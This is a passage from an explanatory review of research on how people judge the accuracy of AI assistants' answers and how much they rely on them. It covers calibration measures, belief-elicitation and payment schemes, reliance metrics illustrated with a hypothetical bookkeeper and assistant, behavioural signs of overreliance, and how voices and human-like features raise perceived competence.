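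A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D, scaled them to add up to 1, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants had to judge from the question, the answer and the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities.

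In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models gave by default. The participants' average AUC was about 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained considerable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to participants.

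The AUC formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so it would give Carl an AUC of 0 and Lewis 0.63. People often repeat round numbers, while models' probabilities rarely tie, so this formula would make people look worse than the models. But the printed formula is probably incomplete, because the paper treats 0.5 as the result of guessing, which is only true if ties count as half.

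Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's answers, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50 percent had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest. There was no evidence that this difference was real.

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The shortest explanations contained only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

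People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People were also much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure."

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people responded to the wording, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the wording reflected the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, an answer was worded as "not sure" if the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" if it was higher.

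| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching improved both measures for all three models, but nobody in the experiment used an assistant that followed this rule. The researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, then selected the trials in which the two happened to match. These trials cannot show whether people who used a matched assistant for a whole session would learn that its wording was informative and pay more attention to it, or get used to it and stop noticing.

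The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on these same trials, which makes the results look better than they would with new data. To check how much this mattered, they tried other thresholds for GPT-3.5. Across all the settings they tried, AUC averaged 0.65 and ECE averaged 0.20. Both are better than with default explanations, but by less than the table shows. A third experiment, in which 81 more people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, gave similar results after the same kind of selection.

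Matched wording improved participants' calibration but not their accuracy, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but still didn't know the correct one. After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own, and they agreed with the model in 82 percent of cases. With GPT-3.5 they got 51 percent right, compared with the model's 52 percent. When they overruled a model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. Wording that signals doubt would be more useful to Rosa, who can look up a deadline when Tally's answer sounds doubtful.

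### How the choice of questions affects the result

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimated all three models. This is well supported for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 but doubtful for GPT-4o-mini, because the team included many questions on which the models were unsure and often wrong, in order to cover a wide range of model confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63 percent of the 336 questions in the experiment. The selection lowered accuracy less for GPT-3.5, from 63 to 55 percent, and hardly at all for PaLM2, from 51 to 50 percent.

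The paper does not report signed overestimation, but its other figures limit the range of possible values. The overconfidence error counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each gap by the confidence in that bin. Because confidence is never more than 1, this error can't exceed the part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence. For GPT-3.5, the overconfidence error was 0.220 and the ECE was 0.264, so underconfident bins contributed at most 0.044. The average overestimate was therefore between 18 and 26 points. The same calculation gives 17 to 29 points for PaLM2, but only 0 to 17 points for GPT-4o-mini.

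People's average confidence in GPT-4o-mini was thus at most about 80 percent, below its 85 percent accuracy on the larger sample. Someone who knew exactly how well the model usually does on trivia would have looked overconfident in this experiment. For the two older models, average confidence was at least about 70 percent for GPT-3.5 and 64 percent for PaLM2, in both cases higher than the model's accuracy on the full test.

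Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people were nearly right on average about how accurate the same generation of ChatGPT was. They gave 911 people ten school mathematics problems each and asked for the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, without showing its answers. The average forecast was 80 percent, and ChatGPT's accuracy was 82 percent. But people expected about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, while ChatGPT's accuracy barely varied with how hard people found a problem. Their overestimates on easy problems and underestimates on hard ones almost cancelled out.

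People may have had similar confidence in the models in both studies. Average confidence in GPT-3.5 was somewhere between 70 and 81 percent in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and Dreyfuss and Raux found 80 percent. Accuracy differed most, at a little over 50 percent in the first study and 82 percent in the second. The designs also differed in other ways. For example, only one study showed people the answers. Still, the comparison suggests that whether people appear to overestimate a model can depend more on the questions researchers choose than on what people think of it. A measured overestimate applies to an assistant's everyday use only if the questions resemble those its users ask.

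### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), in which people decided whether a language model's answers were correct. Participants had an estimated 54 percent chance of recognising a wrong answer if it was medium-length, 25 percent if it was short and 31 percent if it was long. Their chance of recognising a right answer was between 71 and 81 percent. This supports the finding that people often fail to recognise wrong answers, but not a simple rule that longer answers are more misleading, since people did worst with short ones. Participants did not state probabilities, so the results can't be used to calculate whether, or by how much, they overestimated the model's accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants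 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured reliance rather than belief. They found that people's reliance on an assistant followed its accuracy only when people learned whether their answers had been right.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUCs for models' confidence on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. All three models in Steyvers and colleagues' study fall within this range. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25 percent of the time could reduce its errors to 5 percent only by withholding 52 percent of its correct answers. Users who could see such a model's exact confidence would face the same choice between accepting errors and rejecting correct answers.

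Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Developers who want an assistant's wording to match its confidence therefore need to retest that confidence with each new model.

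Higher accuracy also limits how large an overestimate can be. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, even someone who expects every answer to be right overestimates its accuracy by only 5 points, while someone who gives each answer a 70 percent chance of being right underestimates it by 25. Across everyday questions, users are likely to overestimate a very accurate assistant only slightly, if at all. Researchers will find large overestimates only if they look separately at tasks where the assistant still often fails.

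### Forecasts for a whole task

Researchers can ask users how many answers in a set will be right, instead of asking about each one. This is quicker, and it gives a signed overestimation once someone checks the answers. It cannot give an AUC, because users don't say which answers are more likely to be wrong.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of an AI that helped people detect lies, asked participants how many of its five guesses they thought were correct. They answered after they had finished using the AI's advice, because the researchers suspected that asking earlier might affect whether people followed it. When a study measures belief and reliance in the same session, asking about belief first may change how much people rely on the AI, while asking last may record a belief that the session has already changed.

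People are not very good at predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. This finding is more relevant to discrimination than to overestimation because people, like Dana, may have a good idea of how often a model succeeds without knowing on which questions.

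In other studies, people estimate their own scores when using an assistant. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account by the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments with about 500 people. It reports that participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, a popular article about the research, reports that participants typically guessed they had answered about 17 of 20 logic questions correctly, but had actually answered about 13 correctly.

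That gap of four questions measures how much people overestimated their own scores, not how much they overestimated ChatGPT. A person's score also depends on which of ChatGPT's answers they accept. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* notes that ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it, so their guesses exceeded ChatGPT's score by less than they exceeded their own. To separate the two errors, researchers would need to ask each participant to predict both the assistant's score and their own.

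### Bets

Bets can show what people believe without requiring them to state a probability. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a harder version of tic-tac-toe. One robot was red and the other blue, and both chose their moves with the same program. In two groups, one of the robots also explained its moves. After each of three videos, participants bet on which robot would win.

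Explaining moves did not make people significantly more likely to bet on a robot. In the control group, where neither robot explained anything, 57 of 93 bets were on the red robot. The researchers suggest that its colour, its slightly higher voice, where it sat or the moves in the clips may have influenced people. The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the test treated the 93 bets as independent, when 31 people placed three each. If people tended to stick with one robot, the evidence for a preference is weaker than that p-value implies.

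Bets like these show which robot someone favours but not how strongly. A person who thinks the red robot has a 51 percent chance of winning will bet on it, and so will someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance. To estimate the probability a person has in mind, researchers have to vary the alternative to the bet. They might let Rosa choose between getting $10 if Tally's next answer is correct and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning $10. If she prefers the bet on Tally to a 70 percent ticket but would rather have an 80 percent ticket, she thinks Tally's chance of being right is between 70 and 80 percent.

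The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method turns this choice into a single question. Rosa states a probability, and a computer then randomly draws the lottery's chance of winning. If that chance is higher than her stated probability, she gets the lottery ticket. Otherwise, she gets the bet on Tally. Stating her true belief always gives her whichever option she thinks is better.

### Paying people for honest probabilities

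People may answer carelessly if their pay doesn't depend on their answers, so economists often pay for accuracy, but the way they pay can distort the results. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* also tried offering $1.50 to participants who correctly stated how many of the AI's five guesses were right. This rewards people for naming the most likely number, which may differ from the accuracy they expect. If someone believes that each guess has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, they should expect all five to be right 59 percent of the time and exactly four 33 percent of the time, so "five" is their best answer. A researcher would read this as an expectation of 100 percent and record an overestimate caused by the payment.

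A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. As *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains, people cannot improve their score under such a rule by reporting beliefs other than their own. The binarized scoring rule, which Dreyfuss and Raux used, is one example. It pays in chances to win a fixed prize. If a user reports probability q that an answer is correct, their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is correct and 1 − q² if it is wrong. If their true belief is p, their overall chance of winning is

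1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the user reports, and it lowers their chance of winning unless q equals p. A user who believes an answer has an 80 percent chance of being correct has an 84 percent chance of winning if they report 80 percent, and an 83 percent chance if they report 70 percent.

The small difference between those chances may partly explain why the rule works less well in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability under the binarized rule. Any other report was an error. Students who saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning made more errors than those who did not, and their reports shifted towards 50 percent. This shift can be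 tempting because someone who is 99 percent sure but reports 89 percent lowers their chance of winning only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if they are right, and raises it from 2 to 21 percent if they are wrong.

For an accurate assistant, such a shift could hide an overestimate entirely. If Tally is right 95 percent of the time and a user who thinks the figure is 99 percent reports 89 percent, an overestimate of 4 points looks like an underestimate of 6.

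Payment may not be necessary in online studies. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method with simply asking people what they believed. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, reports that neither method made answers more accurate on average, and that both took longer and seemed harder to participants. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than simply asking. Like the urn experiment, this study used probabilities that the researchers gave participants, so it can't show whether payment would make people think harder about an assistant's accuracy. Researchers who want to pay can follow Dreyfuss and Raux, who described the rule in simple terms and put the details behind a button.

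## Measuring whether users follow wrong advice

Confidence ratings measure what users believe about an assistant's answers, but not whether they act on the wrong ones. To study that, researchers borrow a design from research on human advice. A "judge" answers a question alone, sees an "advisor's" answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments on reliance on AI, 20 of which used a design of this kind.

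### Why the first answer matters

Suppose Rosa wrongly tells a client that an expense is deductible, after Tally told her the same. If she thought it wasn't deductible before she asked Tally, the assistant talked her out of a correct answer. If she already thought it was, she would probably have made the same mistake without Tally. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers need her answer from before she saw the advice to tell these cases apart.

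Asking for a first answer also changes people's behaviour. Someone who has already worked through a question is better prepared to spot bad advice, but may be reluctant to give up their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this reluctance helps explain why people in their experiment followed so little good advice.

Paying participants can also distort their answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) paid for correct answers at both stages, and note in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that this may have encouraged hedging. A participant unsure whether to choose A or B could choose A first and B second to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus, whatever they thought of the advice.

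Schemmer and colleagues instead suggest predicting the first answer from how other people answered the same questions without advice. This avoids changing the task, but it can't show whether Rosa herself changed her mind.

Most of these experiments give people advice as a fixed label or text. Jones and colleagues instead had people answer each question before and after discussing it with a language model for up to five minutes. The conversations changed people's answers substantially more often than a one-line hint naming the answer did. Experiments with fixed advice may therefore underestimate how often people follow a chatbot's advice. However, the chatbots in this study were instructed to argue for a particular answer, unlike ordinary assistants.

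### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. It overstates reliance because it includes answers the user would have given anyway. The switch fraction leaves these out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the assistant's answer.

Suppose Rosa and her colleague Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Tally's answers match 70 of Rosa's first answers, and she switches to Tally's answer on 6 of the other 30. Tally's answers match 40 of Ben's, and he switches on 36 of the other 60. Both finally agree with Tally on 76 percent of the questions, but Rosa's switch fraction is 20 percent and Ben's is 60 percent.

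For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Rosa estimates a tax bill at $2,000, sees Tally's estimate of $3,000 and settles on $2,600, her weight of advice is 600/1,000, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted Tally's.

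An average weight can be misleading. If half of users ignore the advice and half adopt it completely, the average is 0.5, though nobody moved halfway. The measure also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. In a study where people guessed the number of beans in a jar, Bo and colleagues excluded extreme weights such as −69.3, which results from moving from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544. Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting one weight to all the estimates together, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, uses this method.

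Researchers also have to choose how far people must move towards advice to count as relying on it. In the bean task, people moved at least slightly towards the advice in 80 percent of trials, more than halfway in 61 percent, and almost all the way in 33 percent.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

None of these measures shows whether the advice was worth following. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculate separate rates for good and bad advice, counting only cases where the advice contradicts the first answer. Bo and colleagues adapted the two rates for language models and combined them in a ratio:

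RLR = good advice followed / all good advice

RSR = bad advice rejected / all bad advice

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

RLR stands for relative LLM reliance, RSR for relative self-reliance and ARR for appropriate reliance ratio. Schemmer and colleagues' version of RLR is relative AI reliance (RAIR). A low RLR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Since 1 − RSR is the rate of following bad advice, an ARR of 1 means that the user follows good and bad advice equally often.

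Studies define bad advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues count only wrong advice that contradicts a correct first answer, so rejecting it leaves the user with the right answer. Bo and colleagues also count wrong advice that differs from a wrong first answer, which is possible when a question has more than two options. With numerical estimates, poor advice can still help someone whose first estimate was worse. If a jar holds 400 beans and Rosa first guesses 100, moving to Tally's estimate of 250 halves her error.

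Suppose Tally contradicts Rosa's first answer to 100 yes-or-no questions. Tally is right on 50 and Rosa is right on the other 50. She follows 40 of the 50 correct pieces of advice and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Tally's maker then adds a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. On another 100 disagreements, again evenly split, she follows 30 correct pieces of advice and 20 wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
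|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bad advice followed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| RLR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ARR | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Correct final answers | 60 | 60 |

After the warning, overreliance fell and the ratio rose, but Rosa still got 60 answers right. Before the warning, she got 40 right by following Tally and 20 by keeping her own answer. Afterwards, she got 30 right each way. Both before and after, she followed good advice 20 percentage points more often than bad advice, so the warning made her follow less advice without helping her choose which advice to follow.

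The ratio can rise even when decisions get worse. If Rosa followed only 10 good pieces of advice and 4 bad ones, her ARR would be 2.5, but she would get 56 answers right. The mix of advice also matters. If 90 pieces of advice were good and 10 were bad, then at the rates in the table she would get 76 answers right before the warning and only 60 after it. Researchers should therefore report both rates and the number of correct decisions along with the ratio.

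All these measures leave out cases where the assistant confirms the user's first answer. This is sensible for measuring changes of mind, but it misses one kind of harm. If Rosa is wrong and Tally agrees with her, she may become more confident and decide not to look the answer up, and the measures won't detect this because her answer stays the same.

### What the two rates show in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86 percent accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

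| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Bad advice rejected (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Correct first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The first group had a high RSR because they rejected most advice, whether it was good or bad. They followed 28 percent of bad advice and 30 percent of good advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

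The highlights led people to follow good advice more often, by nine points, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The researchers argue that people were not simply following more advice in general, since RSR did not fall significantly. However, their results are uncertain enough that the rate of following bad advice could also have risen by nine points. A better test is whether an interface raises the rate of following good advice *more* than the rate of following bad advice.

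*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test. Written explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that they affected people's responses to correct and incorrect advice differently. When most advice is correct, people can improve a score of this kind just by following more of it.

### Separating how much advice people follow from which advice they follow

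Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the AI more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which this standard counts as following the AI too much.

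This standard also treats all mistakes alike. Following wrong advice is a small error of judgment if the AI was almost as likely to be right as the user, and a large one if it was much less likely. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how much people lose by their choices, using four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's first answer.
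- R, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the available information in each case.
- Rₘ is the best score that this ideal user could get if they had to follow the AI as often as the real user does when the two disagree.
- B is the real user's score.

They then divide the real user's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

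In Rosa's case, either fixed policy gets 50 of the 100 answers right. Suppose an ideal user could always tell who was right, and so would get all 100. Before the warning, Rosa follows 70 pieces of advice. An ideal user who had to follow 70 would choose all 50 good ones and 20 bad ones, and get 80 answers right. Rosa gets 60. Her reliance loss is (100 − 80)/50 and her discrimination loss is (80 − 60)/50, so both are 0.4.

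After the warning, she follows 50 pieces of advice, the same number as the ideal user, so her reliance loss falls to zero. But she still often follows the wrong advice, and her discrimination loss rises to 40/50, or 0.8.

These figures depend on what the ideal user could know. If even an ideal user could get only 80 answers right with the available information, Rosa falls short by 20 answers, not 40. When every case involves a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit on the ideal user's score by allowing that user hindsight, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

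A reanalysis applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation used hindsight, so it counted even undetectable errors as failures to tell right advice from wrong, but grouping similar cases supported the same conclusion. In an experiment like this one, a general warning to trust the AI less could have improved results only slightly.

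Reliance loss alone doesn't show overattribution. It can also arise when someone judges the assistant's accuracy correctly and, as in the earlier example, follows every answer because they can't tell good from bad. Suppose Rosa does this when Tally is right in 70 of 100 disagreements. An ideal user who could tell would follow Tally only those 70 times, so Rosa over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition. All of her loss counts as reliance loss, because even an ideal user would get only 70 right if they had to follow every answer.

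### Traces of behaviour in conversation

In ordinary use, people often ask an assistant before they have their own answer, and get several paragraphs back. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept the assistant's argument but not its recommendation, or keep some sentences and reject others. They suggest comparing the wording and meaning of the user's draft with those of the final text, and tracking how suggestions carry over from one turn to the next. Researchers could also log whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions, to gauge how much they check the assistant's answers.

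Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people used the mouse and keyboard. Their 77 participants used a GPT-4 assistant for three tasks. The researchers had planted errors in its answers, so they knew in advance which statements were false. They also instructed the assistant to defend most of these errors if a participant questioned one.

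In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without it. The assistant gave an incorrect ranking, and overreliance was how much worse participants did with the assistant than without it, scaled between the lowest and highest results in the group. In the second task, they summarised a 700-word scientific article with an assistant that misstated 11 details. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with an assistant that gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices. For these two tasks, overreliance was the share of the planted errors that remained in the participant's final text.

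A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues divided the records into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 that met their tests of consistency. They then focused on 18 with significantly high or low overreliance and described five patterns from these.

| Behaviour | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
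|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip planning | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip planning | Did not appear | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Returning to the assistant | Survival ranking | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
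| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly and copied or pasted long blocks | Placed the cursor precisely and changed details |
| Pausing before a question | Survival ranking | Hesitated, questioned the assistant, then accepted its answer | Did not appear |

The last pattern shows that people can doubt wrong advice and still follow it. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." But only nine people showed this pattern, and their assistant had instructions not to back down. An assistant that admitted its mistake when questioned might have produced a different result.

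The scores are imperfect. A short summary may contain few planted errors simply because it leaves out most of the details, even if its writer never noticed the errors. The scores also don't measure underreliance, so someone who deleted true statements along with false ones would look careful. Liu and colleagues gave every segment the participant's score for the whole task, so a segment labelled as high overreliance may not show the participant accepting an error.

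No pattern appeared in all three tasks, and the team says it has too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. These patterns are hypotheses to test on new people and tasks. Even if they hold up, pasting a correct paragraph looks the same in a log as pasting a false one, so an alert triggered by pasting alone would also interrupt people who were right to use the answer.

### What behaviour reveals about belief

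A person who pastes an answer without checking it may think the assistant is excellent, or may just want to finish. Liu and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes for each task, adjusted the tasks so that people would need the assistant to finish in time, and told them to use it. Some participants with high overreliance praised the assistant only faintly, saying for example that it "seemed to provide somewhat accurate answers." The researchers did not measure what participants were thinking as they worked, and they acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

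The cost of checking shows how little a copied answer may reveal. Suppose that Rosa thinks Tally has probability *p* of being right, that a wrong answer would cost her *L*, and that checking costs *c* and always reveals the truth. Leaving the answer unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so she saves money by not checking if

p > 1 − c/L

If checking takes $5 worth of her time and an error costs $20, she should skip the check whenever she thinks Tally is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If an error costs $200, the threshold rises to 97.5 percent. If she weighs the costs this way, she might copy the answer in the first case even with a fairly low opinion of Tally, but copying it in the second suggests a very high one.

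In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. The money may have made them try harder on their own, so the drop in requests doesn't show that they thought less of the AI.

How much people say they rely on an AI is also only a moderate guide to how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two among its participants, so self-rated reliance accounted for 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Part of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, but other influences could explain much of it.

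Behaviour can also change while trust does not. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlighted words followed more good advice than the other group, but their average trust in the AI was similar (4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45). A researcher who observed only their decisions might have concluded that the highlights had increased their trust.

Rejecting advice is just as ambiguous. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who get advice from another person usually move towards it but give too much weight to their own first judgment. If the same happens with AI, someone who moves only a third of the way towards Tally's estimate may still think Tally is the better judge.

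Researchers can learn more from behaviour by varying the stakes. If Rosa leaves Tally's answers unchecked when an error costs $20 or $50 but starts checking at $100, the formula implies that she thinks Tally is between 90 and 95 percent likely to be right. This works only if she weighs costs as the formula assumes, and a tired or hurried person may not. Asking her for a probability is simpler. If her answer doesn't match her behaviour, the researcher has a reason to look for causes other than her opinion of Tally.

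## Features of the assistant that raise perceived competence

If Tally's maker gives it a face, a first name and a cheerful voice without changing the model, its answers stay exactly as accurate as before. If Rosa, the bookkeeper, now expects more of them to be right, the new features have raised her expectations without good reason. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that human-like language, such as empathetic replies and social pleasantries, can have this effect.

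The best way to test whether a feature raises perceived competence is to randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without it. Much of the evidence on human-like design is weaker. Many studies find that people who think an assistant is human-like also trust it more. But someone who enjoys using chatbots may rate them highly on everything, so this correlation doesn't show that a more human-like design would raise trust.

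Researchers often give the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is small by convention and means that about 58 percent of the people who saw the feature score above the average of those who didn't.

### Social responses to computers

The idea that human-like features inflate perceived competence owes a lot to the communication researcher Clifford Nass. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). *Talking body*, a study of human-like bodies and voices, describes some of the early experiments. People rated a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

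In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were reluctant to criticise the computer directly. But there were only ten students in each group.

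Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups (d = −0.03). Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new to them. If so, social responses to chatbots should also fade. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a newer machine for comparison. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both. Both averages are close to the 5.6 that students gave in 1994 when they rated the tutor on the same computer that had taught them. This fits the second explanation, though a different group of students might give higher ratings for many other reasons.

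Even the original result is weak evidence of perceived competence, because the rating combined 21 items and gave adjectives such as *competent* and *knowledgeable* the same weight as *fun*, *warm* and *polite*. A student could also rate a computer more kindly without believing that it was a better tutor.

Other social responses to machines have proved narrower than the theory suggests. *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of considerate behaviour for use with robots, and found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people. Researchers therefore have to test each human-like feature rather than assume it will make people credit a machine with human abilities.

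### Appearance, gesture and voice

Tusseyeva and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people usually rate robots as more intelligent when the robots look more human or make human-like gestures. A robot's tone of voice and talking speed also affect these ratings. Appearance seems to affect them partly by setting expectations. People expect a humanoid robot to be about as intelligent as a person and a robot dog about as intelligent as a dog.

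One experiment in the review used two animated characters, a human-like one called Billie with a child's voice and a robot-like one called Vince with a machine voice. Each participant met one of them and rated its competence twice, first after it introduced itself and again after it gave a presentation. The average rating rose if the character gestured as it spoke and fell if it didn't. This happened with both characters. The review does not report how large the changes were.

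For chatbots, the best evidence is on voice. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but half of them also heard a synthetic voice read the answers out. Participants rated each answer from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate", and at the end rated the system on five qualities adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire.

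People who heard the voice gave higher accuracy ratings (p < 0.001). They also rated the system as more human-like, but the reported statistics imply a d of only about 0.17. The human-likeness score included competence as one of its five qualities, so it doesn't measure human-likeness alone. The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they would check the answers elsewhere. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effects of voice on human-likeness and perceived accuracy in 1,530 adults aged 18 to 78.

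A voice can therefore make the same answer seem more accurate. It is less clear whether this made people's judgments worse, because the researchers didn't compare ratings of right and wrong answers. The people who only read the answers may have been too sceptical.

### Names, pictures and first-person language

In the 2024 experiment, Cohn and colleagues also varied whether each answer began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Overall, the phrase did not affect how human-like or accurate people thought the system was. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate but answers about careers as less accurate. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to ignore a phrase that began every answer, so the result may not apply to an assistant that says "I" throughout a conversation.

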